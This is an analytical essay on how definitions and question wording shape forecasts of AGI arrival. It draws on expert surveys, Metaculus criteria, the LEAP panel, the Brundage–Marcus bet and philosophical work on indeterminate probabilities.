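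Adamczewski proposes treating the two questions as framings of the same question and combining the answers with equal weight. Combining them with medians instead of averages gives a 20% chance by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. The practical argument for this is that people will remember a single headline number anyway, and publishing two lets them choose the one they already believe. Adamczewski also recommends quoting at least two points on the curve and showing how much the respondents disagree. For 2048, the middle half of them gave chances ranging from 1% to 60%.

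Combining the two answers into a single date, 2073, is reasonable if the gap between them is a framing effect, because then neither answer deserves priority. It is less reasonable if the groups pictured different events, because 2073 would then be nobody's forecast for either event. Adamczewski acknowledges in a footnote that purists might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" rather than divided, and replies that Grace and colleagues had already combined the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers. That is a fair point about consistency, but those two versions clearly concern the same event, while the questions about tasks and occupations may not.

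The FAOL answers for 2080 and 2100 form two large clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%, with much less in between. The HLMI answers show no such strong split in any year. Opposite views of AI progress should have split both groups, since people were randomly assigned to them. The FAOL split may instead come from the wording, if some people read it as "could do the job" and others as "has taken the job". But it could also arise because thinking about particular jobs divides people in a way that thinking about tasks does not.

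### Why other surveys can't be compared directly

Wording varies even more between surveys than within this one, but attributing the differences in their dates to their definitions can be misleading. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey that illustrates the problem. Zhang and colleagues asked when machines would collectively be able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks "better than the median human paid to do that task". This is easier to satisfy than the wording used by Grace and colleagues because it allows the machines to miss some tasks, compares them with the median worker and has no cost limit. The date should therefore be earlier, or at least no later.

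When Zhang and colleagues processed both sets of answers in the same way, the 289 people who answered the looser question in 2019 gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2060, compared with 2058 for the stricter question in 2016. They describe this as stability in experts' beliefs. But the looser definition could have moved the date earlier while three years of experience moved it later, with the two effects canceling out.

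There is some evidence that this happened. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues also gave the original wording to people who had taken the 2016 survey. Among the 49 whose answers they could match, the 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076. The strict wording therefore gave 2076 in 2019 and the loose wording gave 2060, which is at least the expected order. But the shift among the 49 wasn't statistically significant, and they were not a random part of the 2019 sample. In 2016, when everyone answered the same question, their date was only four years later than the whole sample's, so their general outlook probably explains only a little of the 16-year difference. The strict question also included the assumption that science would continue undisturbed.

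*2022 AI expert survey results*, the first report on the next round of Grace's survey, warns that the reworded 2019 data are mostly not comparable with those of 2016 or 2022. A member of Zhang's team notes in a comment below the report that the people they recontacted had received exactly the original question. The answers from those 49 people are better evidence of the effect of time alone than the answers from the much larger new sample.

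The more recent AI 2025 forecasting survey gave a far earlier median date, 2030, for HLMI, which it defined as AI that is better than people at every cognitive task. The result appears in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, an announcement from the forecasting group AI Futures Project.

| Year and respondents | Event | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| 2016, AI researchers | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2061 |
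| 2019, AI researchers | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median paid worker | 2060 |
| 2019, 49 researchers from the 2016 survey | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2076 |
| 2022, AI researchers | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2060 |
| 2023, AI researchers | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| 2023, AI researchers | Every occupation, better and more cheaply | 2116 |
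| 2025, participants in a forecasting exercise | Every cognitive task, better | 2030 |

The difference in wording may explain some of the 17-year gap between the 2047 and 2030 forecasts. The 2025 definition leaves out physical tasks and doesn't require machines to be cheaper than people, so machines could meet it before robots can do physical work such as plumbing. But the respondents and the survey date also changed, and either could account for much of the gap. With the wording unchanged, the researchers' date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. In the 2023 survey, people who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. People who choose to spend time forecasting AI progress could easily differ from conference authors by as much. The forecasts were also combined differently. AI Futures Project took the median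 of the participants' median dates, whereas Grace and colleagues averaged the respondents' full probability curves.

A good record on one year's benchmarks evidently doesn't show which group's date for HLMI to believe. The AI 2025 participants were about right on that year's benchmark scores, although they underestimated revenue growth. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared participants who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later, and found that the two groups did about equally well. Those who expected it later did slightly better, but the difference could be chance.

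To isolate the effect of the definitions, researchers would have to survey one sample in a single month and randomly assign each respondent one of several definitions. Grace and colleagues came close in 2023, but they changed the surrounding questions along with the definition.

### The 2023 dates three years later

These dates record what people thought at the time, and some now look too late. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked when AI could solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, without further human input. The 50% date was 2050, 27 years away and three years after the date for HLMI. In September 2026, OpenAI's models solved one of the Millennium problems, Navier–Stokes, with the computer-checked proof that AGI Society describes.

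Forecasters could consistently put the problem later than HLMI, because HLMI only requires machines to do better than people, and people hadn't solved these problems either. The forecast is also consistent with the Navier–Stokes proof, since a 50% date of 2050 leaves some chance of a much earlier solution. Experts still disagreed widely in 2025. Sarma and colleagues report a survey that year in which a quarter of them gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave only 30%. "Solve a Millennium Prize problem" leaves little room for different readings compared with "every task", so most of that disagreement was probably about how fast AI would improve.

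Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers for a fourth time in 2024, but in October 2025 AI Impacts still listed the results as "coming soon", and they don't seem to have been published since. The latest published forecasts from the series are therefore from the October 2023 survey, including the 10% chance of HLMI by 2027.

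## Probabilities when a definition has several readings

Someone who hears that "AGI will arrive by 2040" may not know which event the forecaster means, but they can still estimate how likely the sentence is to come true. They can list its possible precise readings, estimate the probability of each, and combine the results. The calculation is simple, but interpreting the result is harder if the forecaster never had one particular reading in mind.

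### Combining the readings

Number the readings 1 to n. Each has its own arrival date, T₁ to Tₙ, and its own weight, w₁ to wₙ, and the weights add up to 1. The probability that the sentence comes true by year t is

P(T ≤ t) = w₁ × P(T₁ ≤ t) + … + wₙ × P(Tₙ ≤ t)

Statisticians call this a mixture. Suppose a listener thinks "AGI" could mean machines that do most desk work, all desk work, or all work including physical jobs, in each case at least as well as a typical worker. The listener gives these readings weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and expects machines to meet them in 2028, 2034 and 2046 on average, with standard deviations (how far the date typically falls from its average) of 2, 5 and 12 years. If the dates for each reading follow a bell curve, the probabilities are as follows.

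| Reading | Weight | By 2030 | By 2040 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most desk work | 0.3 | 84% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| All desk work | 0.4 | 21% | 88% | nearly 100% |
| All work | 0.3 | 9% | 31% | 63% |
| **Combined** | | **36%** | **75%** | **89%** |

The 36% for 2030 combines the listener's probabilities for three different events. It is much too low for most desk work and too high for the other two. An accounting firm deciding whether to train new bookkeepers would do better with the separate figures. The combined figure suits someone who has to act before finding out which meaning applies, such as a person offered a bet on "AGI by 2030" whose terms are in a sealed envelope.

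The listener should also adjust the weights on the readings after hearing the forecast. Suppose the forecaster has much the same outlook as the listener and is over 90% sure of AGI by 2031. The listener thinks the probability of AGI by then is 93% if it means AI that can do most desk work, 27% if it means all desk work, and 11% if it means all work. The forecaster therefore very likely means most desk work.

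### How much of the uncertainty comes from wording

The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, splits neatly into a part due to wording and a part due to everything else. Let μ be the overall average date and μ_d the average date under reading d. The distance between the actual date and μ is then the sum of two distances:

T − μ = (T − μ_d) + (μ_d − μ)

Square both sides and average over all the possibilities. The product of the two distances averages out to zero, because under each reading the date's deviations above and below μ_d cancel. This leaves

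Var(T) = [w₁σ₁² + … + wₙσₙ²] + [w₁(μ₁ − μ)² + … + wₙ(μₙ − μ)²]

where σ is the standard deviation under each reading. The left bracket is the average variance within readings, which remains even after someone explains what the word means. The right bracket is the variance between the readings' average dates, which comes from the wording.

In the example, μ is 2035.8. The variance within readings is 0.3 × 2² + 0.4 × 5² + 0.3 × 12², or about 54. The variance between them is 0.3 × 7.8² + 0.4 × 1.8² + 0.3 × 10.2², or about 51. Wording therefore accounts for about 48% of the total variance.

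That overstates how much asking would reduce the listener's uncertainty in years, because variance is in squared years. Removing the part due to wording lowers the standard deviation from 10.3 years to 7.4, a 28% reduction, and this is an average over the possible answers. If the forecaster replies "most desk work", the listener's standard deviation drops to 2 years. If the reply is "all work", it rises to 12, so the listener understands the forecast better but is less sure of the date than before asking.

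The split also requires every reading to have an average date. If there is any chance that machines will never do all work, neither the average nor the variance exists. The mixture formula still works, since it uses only the probability of arrival by a given year.

### When one definition entails another

A machine that does all work also does all desk work, so the stricter definition can't be more likely than the looser one to be met by a given date. The survey answers about tasks and occupations appeared to break this rule.

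Forecasters can lose money if they give an event a higher probability than another event it implies. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that machines will do all work by 2035, but only a 20% chance that they will do all desk work by then. The forecaster should be willing to pay 30 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if machines do all work, and to sell for 20 cents a ticket that pays $1 if they do all desk work. Making both trades immediately loses the forecaster 10 cents, which no outcome recovers. If machines do all work by 2035, the two payouts cancel out. If they do only the desk work, the forecaster owes another dollar, and otherwise neither ticket pays.

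A forecast can break the rule even when its average dates are in the right order. The bell curves in the example follow the rule from 2026 onward, but for 2025 they give all work a 4.0% chance and all desk work only 3.6%. This happens because the wide curve for all work spreads probability in both directions, including into the past. A forecaster in late 2026 can rule those years out, but if the standard deviation for all work were 20 years instead of 12, the impossible ordering would last until 2030. Someone who is very unsure about a hard milestone therefore has to put most of the extra uncertainty on later dates.

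The rule also requires each phrase to keep the same reading, so the survey respondents were not incoherent if they pictured physical work only when they read "occupations".

### What the weights mean

If the forecaster meant one particular reading and the listener doesn't know which, the weights the listener gives to the readings are ordinary probabilities. The listener can find out which reading was meant by asking the forecaster or reading what the forecaster has written elsewhere.

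But perhaps the forecaster never considered whether "AGI" covers plumbing, and other people's use of the word doesn't settle it either. The philosopher Hartry Field, in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* (2000), gives an example from physics. Before Newton, people didn't distinguish mass from weight, so "heavier than" could have meant either "has more mass than" or "weighs more than". If an object on the moon has more mass than one on Earth but weighs less, there is no fact about whether it is "heavier" in their sense.

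Some philosophers, notably Timothy Williamson, think such questions have answers that we can't know. On this view, the weights are still ordinary probabilities about a hidden fact. Field finds the position "beyond belief" because it blurs the difference between a question nobody can answer and one that has no answer. There are presumably facts about the inside of a black hole that no one will ever learn, but whether a moderately rich man counts as "rich" doesn't seem to be such a fact.

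Field proposes instead that a person's degree of belief in a claim should equal the probability that the claim is determinately true. Philosophers often take "determinately true" to mean true on every acceptable reading. Field thinks this definition is circular, because deciding which readings are acceptable already requires the idea of determinacy, but it is good enough for a calculation.

In the example, "AGI arrives by 2030" is determinately true only if machines do all work by then, which has a probability of 9%. It is determinately false only if they can't even do most desk work, which has a probability of 16%. In the remaining 75% of cases, the sentence is true on some readings and false on others. A follower of Field would therefore believe to degree 0.09 that AGI arrives by 2030 and to degree 0.16 that it doesn't. Ordinary probabilities for a claim and its denial add up to 1, but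 these add up to 0.25, and the shortfall is the probability that the question will have no determinate answer. The follower would still be certain that AGI either arrives by 2030 or doesn't, because that is true on every reading. (Field later changed his mind about this last part. In *No fact of the matter* (2003), he argues for giving up the law that every claim of the form "A or not A" holds.)

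This approach has the advantage of separating ignorance from indeterminacy. Someone who doesn't know the result of a fair coin toss gives heads and tails a probability of 0.5 each, while someone who is sure that a man is a borderline case of "rich" gives 0 to both "rich" and "not rich".

A case in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* (Williams, 2014) shows that the approach is incomplete. Suppose the made-up word "hails" is indeterminate between "heads" and "tails". The chance that a fair coin lands hails is 50% on either reading, so 50% seems the obvious degree of belief. But the coin can't land determinately hails or determinately not hails, so Field's rule gives 0 for both landing hails and not landing hails.

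The two readings of "most human professions", by number of professions and by number of workers, could produce the same problem. Suppose a forecaster is sure that machines will satisfy exactly one reading by 2035 and thinks each is equally likely. The forecaster can tell everyone that the chance is 50%, whichever reading they prefer. Field's two zeros correctly indicate that the result will be disputed, but they leave out the 50% chance.

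### Reporting a range

Williams develops an alternative in which a person has one degree of belief for each reading. For "AGI by 2030", these are 84%, 21% and 9%, and for "hails" there is just one number, 50%. The highest and lowest AGI figures match Field's (84% is 1 minus his 16%) because each reading entails the next looser one.

It is less clear how to act on a range. Williams imagines a selfish man about to enter a machine that makes it indeterminate whether the person who comes out is still him. For a small sum now, he can make that person rich. If he had a 50% chance of surviving, he could average the two outcomes, and with the values Williams assigns to them he should invest. When his survival is indeterminate, he can't take that average. Investing is best if the person who comes out is him and worst if not, and in Williams's model he may invest or not. Williams adds a rule for choosing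 at random, in which the chance of picking each option matches the share of readings that favor it.

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that a perfectly rational person always has exact probabilities. His argument uses a series of bets, which can be adapted to AGI. Suppose someone is offered a bet that pays $150 if AGI arrives by 2030 and loses $100 if it doesn't, and then a second bet that pays $150 if it doesn't arrive by then and loses $100 if it does. Accepting both guarantees a profit of $50, however a judge interprets "AGI". But a person whose probability of arrival ranges from 9% to 84% could miss that profit by turning down the first bet because it looks bad at 9%, and the second because it looks bad at 84%.

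Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga's assumptions about rationality are too strong and that people with ranges of probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Williams suggests that they can either keep track of their earlier choices so that later ones don't conflict with them, or make up their minds arbitrarily when they have to act. Someone who took AGI to mean AI that can do all work, and so turned down the bet on its arrival, would then accept the bet against it.

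A forecaster can also keep a single number. In *Degree supervaluational logic* (2010), Williams explores the idea that belief in a claim should match its degree of determinacy, which in simple cases is the share of readings on which it is true. The mixture formula still applies, but each weight measures a reading's share of the total rather than the probability that someone meant that reading.

Counting readings is an unreliable basis for a forecast, though. With equal weights, the three readings give a 38% chance of AGI by 2030. If someone splits "most desk work" into two versions with slightly different lists of jobs, there are four readings and the chance rises to 50%, even though nobody has learned anything new about AI. Williams allows for weights based on something other than counting, but admits that any way of constructing them is likely to be controversial.

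For a published forecast, a separate probability for each reading seems best. Elga's objection is about a person making a series of bets, but a forecaster who publishes three numbers can leave the betting to readers who know which event they care about. People who have to use the word "AGI" on its own, for example in a contract, also need to know the 75% chance that AGI will exist in 2030 under some readings but not others, which a single figure of 36% doesn't show.

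### Is AGI like the Bay Area?

One defense of loose definitions is that they work well enough until the event is close. In June 2026, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared a definition of AGI to "the Bay Area", a destination that is clear from far away but open to dispute as you get closer. A driver leaving New York for the Bay Area doesn't have to choose between San Francisco and San Jose for days.

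The variance formula supports part of this. Suppose that as AGI gets closer, forecasters become twice as sure of the date under each reading, which halves the standard deviations, while the average dates stay the same. In the example, the variance within readings falls from about 54 to 14 and the variance between them stays at about 51, so the share due to wording rises from 48% to 79%. Doubling the original standard deviations, as if AGI were further off, lowers the share to 19%.

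But the variance due to wording is 51 in all three cases. Wording matters less for distant events only because the other uncertainty is so large, and a planner who needs to know whether robots will do physical work by 2040 should ask about that now. The comparison with a drive to the Bay Area also assumes that the readings are close together relative to the time remaining. San Francisco and San Jose are about 50 miles apart, which matters little to someone in New York. In the example, the average dates for the readings span 18 years, twice the nine years from late 2026 to the overall average.

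*Disagreement on AGI Suggests It's Near*, a January 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, had already used a similar comparison, in which travelers to New York start to disagree once they have to choose between Brooklyn and Broadway. It concludes that AGI must be close because people disagree so much about whether it is already here. Such disagreement is reasonable evidence that AGI is close on the loosest reading. But in the example, people could disagree from 2028, when machines do most desk work, until 2046. During those 18 years, the disagreement alone would be little indication of how soon machines will do all work.

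Some people think the loosest readings have already been met. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* describes a 2026 commentary in Nature in which Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argue that general intelligence exists "by reasonable standards". If the listener in the example came to accept that machines already do most desk work, the combined probability that AGI has arrived would be at least 30%. Further tests could raise that figure by showing that machines also meet a stricter reading, but couldn't show whether 30% was the right weight for the loose one.

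### How much disagreement is about definitions

Sarma and colleagues conclude in a report for RAND, a research organization, that ambiguous definitions drive "some, but not all" of the disagreement between forecasters.

Sarma and colleagues argue that forecasters have different targets even when they all say "AGI". A system may first exist inside a laboratory, later become part of widely used products, and only then measurably affect the economy. With earlier technologies, these stages could be far apart. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Sarma and colleagues also cite policy exercises from 2024 in which participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

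Sarma and colleagues argue that not all of the disagreement is about wording, because people with similar training, in the same organization and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. They cite a forecasting tournament in which skilled generalist forecasters and subject experts still disagreed substantially about AI risks after months of structured discussion. The tournament was about risk rather than arrival dates, but months of discussion should have cleared up most misunderstandings about words. Sarma and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement to different views on whether larger versions of current systems will be enough for AGI, how fast AI will spread through the economy, and how quickly it will improve after reaching human level.

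The conclusion seems right, but it doesn't include a percentage. Researchers could calculate one by randomly assigning definitions to survey respondents and comparing the variance between the groups' average forecast dates with the variance within each group.

Even that percentage wouldn't completely separate disagreements about wording from disagreements about facts, because forecasters also disagree about how far apart the readings are. Someone who expects companies to deploy AGI within months of its invention will give nearly the same date for "exists" and "is in wide use", while someone who expects AI to spread as slowly as electricity did will put those dates decades apart. They could agree on every definition and on the date of the invention, and still disagree about how much it matters which stage a question refers to.

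## Settling a forecast by fixed criteria or by human judges

A forecaster who publishes a separate probability for each reading of "AGI" still needs a way to tell later which forecasts came true. Whoever writes a forecasting question can specify in advance the tests a machine must pass, or name people who will decide when the time comes.

### The clairvoyant test

Decision analysts, who help organizations make choices under uncertainty, check the wording of a question by imagining a clairvoyant who knows every fact about the future but can't read the questioner's mind. The question is clear if the clairvoyant could answer it without asking what it meant. SmartOrg's textbook *Decision Analysis for the Professional* (2021) places this check directly before assigning numbers.

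"Will machines do most jobs by 2040?" fails the clairvoyance test, because even someone who could see the future would have to ask how to count jobs. They could answer "Will the official US unemployment rate exceed 15% in any month before 2041?" by looking up the figures, so that question passes. But it is a poor substitute for the first. A deep recession alone could push unemployment above 15%, and unemployment could stay low even if machines took over most of today's jobs, because people might find new ones.

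O'Reilly's *Handbook of Decision Analysis* says that distinctions between outcomes should be "both clear and useful". The unemployment question is clear but not very useful to someone who wants to know about AI. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, known for his forecasting tournaments, describes this as a trade-off between rigor and relevance. A question rigorous enough to score is often about something slightly different from what people wanted to know.

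### Model cars and Montezuma's Revenge

The best-known fixed criteria for general AI belong to Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, a question that has been open on the forecasting website since 2020. It requires a single unified system, rather than several specialized programs joined together, that can do four things:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest
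- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader can tell what a pronoun refers to
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the US college admissions exam, using only images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
- learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play

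A typical college-educated person is supposed to find all of this easy.

*When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020) sets a harder target on the same website. The machine must pass a two-hour Turing test in which participants can exchange text, images and audio files, and the judges try their best to identify it. It must assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people. It must also average at least 90% on a large set of exam-style questions compiled by a team under Dan Hendrycks, and score highly on a benchmark of programming problems. Here, each task need only be one that some people can complete.

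These criteria are far more definite than "most human professions", but someone still has to judge whether they have been met. According to the text reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, the machine must assemble the car "satisfactorily", a "sufficiently similar" demonstration is enough, and Metaculus administrators decide whether a Turing test was well designed.

Manifold, a betting site with its own version of the stricter question, lists three ways to settle it. Someone can demonstrate a system that meets all the criteria. The system's developers can instead make a confident and credible statement that it would meet them, without demonstrating tasks such as assembling a car. Failing that, a committee of the question's author and two AI experts chosen by the author can decide by majority vote.

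### How the criteria age

Neither question had resolved when Metaculus listed them together in late October 2026. *When will the first general AI system be devised* was still open in early December, with a median date of April 15, 2030. The table shows how the medians have moved. The 2021 figure comes from Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), the 2022 figures come from Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, and the others come from the question pages.

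| When forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | 2036 | – |
| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| January 2025 | December 2026 | – |
| October 2025 | August 2027 | October 2033 |
| March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |
| December 2026 | – | April 2030 |

Between January 2025 and October 2026, the forecast date for weakly general AI moved nine months later, although AI improved greatly in that time. The date for the harder target moved almost three years earlier between October 2025 and October 2026. Progress in AI alone is unlikely to explain both changes, because it should have brought both dates closer. More plausibly, forecasters are less worried about whether a machine could pass the easier tests than about whether anyone will run them and the website will accept the result.

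The Loebner Prize, a Turing test competition, shows how a forecast can go unsettled. It was last held in 2019, and nobody ever won its silver medal. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) opened that September, and its five forecasters gave a median date of July 2031. Metaculus resolved it as "Ambiguous" about a month later, so none of the five forecasts could be judged right or wrong.

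The question about weakly general AI remains usable because it requires only a test "of the type" that would win the medal, but someone has to decide which tests qualify. The website's administrators looked at transcripts of past contests and concluded that the judges should be reasonably well informed and should try to catch the machine out. GPT-4.5's success in five-minute games is therefore probably not enough, because the judges were not chosen for their expertise.

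People disagree about which of the four tests is the main obstacle. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the Turing test is the hardest because it is the only one with an opponent. A bettor quoted in Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* was more worried about the requirement for a unified system and about Montezuma's Revenge, a video game from 1984. A developer whose models prove new theorems has little to gain from showing that one of them can also finish such an old game within 100 hours of play.

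The SAT criterion has a different problem, which is that its condition on training data has become harder to check. By 2025, GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics on the ten-domain test, so a 75th-percentile score is no longer much of a challenge. But developers train language models on vast amounts of text from the internet, where old SAT papers are easy to find, and a developer may be unable to show that the training data included fewer than ten of them.

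In the October 2026 forecasts, the lower quartile for weakly general AI was September 23, 2026, which had already passed. Outdated forecasts may partly explain this, but a past date could also be reasonable. Under the rules Manifold gives for the stricter question, the resolution date is the day someone first publicly described the successful system, even if the judgment comes later. If the same rule applies here, forecasters may think there is a fair chance that an existing system qualifies but nobody has yet established that it does.

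Fixed criteria can also change. Barnett's question opened in August 2020, but its exam questions date from September 2020 and its programming benchmark from 2021, so someone must have revised the criteria after forecasting began. The easier question's name changed. In 2021, Astral Codex Ten described the question's four tests as a definition of the "first AGI", although it added that they were easier than being "fully human level intelligent". The website now calls a machine that passes them "weakly general". A reader who remembers only that forecasters once expected AGI in 2036 would compare that date with the wrong question today.

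Forecasters may not answer a question as written, even when its criterion is exact. Hadshar describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 forecasters made predictions about catastrophic risks over four months in 2022. In a survey afterward, the organizers asked for the probability of "transformative AI" by 2070, defined as any scenario in which world output in one year exceeds 115% of its previous peak. They also asked, without using that term, how likely the same growth was by 2100.

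The definition mentions AI only in its title, so the two questions differ only in their deadlines, and the probability for 2100 can't be lower than the one for 2070. Yet the experts' median forecast was 16% by 2070 and 10% by 2100. Some experts presumably responded to the words "transformative AI" rather than to the growth figure.

### Asking a panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) relies on human judges to decide whether AGI exists. It regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters, who have strong records on shorter-range questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a question about AGI that LEAP asked its panelists between April 20 and May 11, 2026. They gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panelists will agree that AGI exists, and the year in which they would expect that agreement,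 assuming it happens.

The question defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every primarily non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The standard is human performance in 2025.
- Running it costs no more than 5 times as much as equivalent human labor.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority will agree before 2100. If a majority does agree, the median forecast for when is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

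The median year of 2050 assumes that the majority will agree at some point this century. Multiplying the experts' figures by 0.8, the median probability of such agreement, removes that assumption and gives a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. Linear interpolation between the last two points puts the 50% mark around 2057. This is only approximate, since the median probability and the median year needn't come from the same people, but 2050 is clearly too early to be the year by which these experts think AGI is as likely as not.

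A clairvoyant could answer the panel's question by counting votes. The panelists who cast those votes will have a harder job, because they must decide which tasks are "economically useful" and which occupations are "primarily non-physical". The question therefore passes the clairvoyant test by asking about a future opinion. The forecaster has to combine two judgments:

P(majority agrees) = P(AGI exists) × P(majority agrees if it exists) + P(AGI doesn't exist) × P(majority agrees if it doesn't)

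One forecaster could answer 80% because they are certain that machines will meet the definition but see a 20% chance that the panel of judges won't agree that they have. Another could trust the panel completely and think that machines have an 80% chance of meeting the definition. A government preparing for such machines would want to know which one the forecaster meant.

The date has the same problem. If machines met both conditions in 2040 but the panelists argued for five years about whether they had, a forecaster who foresaw this would answer 2045.

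Panelists may also apply a different definition from the one in the question. A footnote in the same article describes AGI as a commercial system that outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This requires better performance than the question's 90th percentile, but "the vast majority" of tasks overall is a looser requirement than 90% of the tasks in every occupation. A panelist who votes in 2045 with the footnote in mind could reject a machine that meets the question's definition.

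### Vote shares reported as probabilities

An earlier LEAP question led to a public dispute about what such forecasts mean. In 2025, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and predicted what percentage of panelists would choose each one as the best match for what had happened. On average, experts answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. The institute that runs the panel initially presented these figures as the chances of each scenario.

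Critics objected that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. Suppose one expert is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" and everyone else will choose "moderate". That expert answers 23% but gives rapid progress no chance of winning the vote. Another expert sees a 23% chance that everyone will choose "rapid" and a 77% chance that nobody will. This expert also answers 23% if they report the average of the possible shares. To infer the probability from the answer, a reader would have to know how divided the expert expects the panel to be.

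One of the report's authors defended the original presentation. The method treats the panel's later judgment as the truth, so the author thought the figures could still represent the probability that reality best matches each scenario. The institute nevertheless revised the report in early December 2025, and it now describes 23% as the share of panelists whom the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario. The correction was justified because the new wording describes what the experts answered. The 2026 AGI question doesn't have this problem because forecasters give the probability that the vote will pass 50%.

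The exchange also showed that people can interpret the same scenario very differently. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and robots in some modern homes can make coffee and load a dishwasher. A critic thought this was already close to AGI and far too ambitious for the slowest option. According to the author, some respondents believed AI had reached this level by 2025. If people disagree this much about whether a detailed description fits the present, the panel could easily split over a future machine.

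### One philosopher and a bet

The XPT's organizers also asked for the probability that a single judge would affirm that AGI exists. The judge was Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who helped run the 2012–2013 survey. The median superforecaster gave 1% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100. The five AI specialists who answered gave 9%, 46% and 87%. Having one judge avoids split votes, but it makes the forecast depend on one person's standards. It also requires a plan for replacing Bostrom, who would turn 127 in 2100.

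The superforecasters gave quite different answers when other definitions took Bostrom's place.

| Event | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 20.5% by 2050, 74.8% by 2100 |
| One system passes four fixed tests, including a two-hour Turing test | 50% by 2060 |
| Cheap AI can fully substitute for human labor, or transforms the world as much | 13% by 2070 |

Hadshar notes that forecasters expected AGI later when asked about it directly than when asked when Bostrom would affirm that it exists. These answers could be consistent, because Bostrom might affirm that AGI exists long before machines can cheaply replace all human labor. The respondents also differed. 78 superforecasters answered the direct question in the follow-up survey, and only about 30 answered the one about Bostrom.

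Fixed tests didn't produce noticeably more agreement than a human judge. During the tournament, the spread of superforecasters' answers narrowed by 38% on the question settled by four tests and by 42% on the question settled by Bostrom's judgment.

The tournament used reciprocal scoring for its long-range questions because it was impractical to wait until 2100 to reward the best forecasters. This method rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. On the question about Bostrom, they therefore had an incentive to predict how others would forecast his opinion. That may still produce good forecasts if thoughtful people converge on the truth, but the method doesn't penalize a misunderstanding that all the forecasters share.

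In December 2024, Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet Gary Marcus that AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The bet combines written tasks with a panel of judges. Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice if Brundage wins, and Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice if he loses. The bet is worth taking for Brundage only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 10 in 11, or about 91%. Marcus could accept it if he thought Brundage's chance was anything lower than that, so the odds are weak evidence of what he expects.

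Four of the tasks are things ordinary adults can do, such as following the plot of a new film or learning a new video game. Two need professional skill: writing a legal brief without invented cases, and writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code. The last four are at the limit of human ability and include books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and "paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries". Even if AI completes all six of the easier tasks, Brundage still needs it to complete at least two of the hardest four.

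Under the agreement, nobody has to run a test to settle the forecast. The judges can count a task as feasible even if no system has attempted it, as long as it would take only about a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work. A single system doesn't have to do everything, but ten completely separate ones wouldn't count. The judges can consult anyone and take months to decide.

Marcus and Brundage have nonetheless had to clarify the tasks since agreeing on them. They originally asked for AI that could convert "arbitrary" mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. After a mathematician objected, they limited the proofs to those that build on existing formal libraries or that need no more than a certain number of additional pages, though they had yet to choose that number. The AI must succeed on all 20 test papers.

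The science task will be harder to clarify. If Brundage put forward OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, the judges would have to decide whether it was paradigm-shifting and how much the people involved had contributed. Their discretion makes the bet workable, but anyone forecasting the result has to predict how the judges will decide.

### A contract that depended on AGI

Under the partnership that Microsoft and OpenAI formed in 2019, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. The original contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the 36-page contract defines AGI in almost exactly the words of OpenAI's charter, as a system that outperforms humans at "most economically valuable work".

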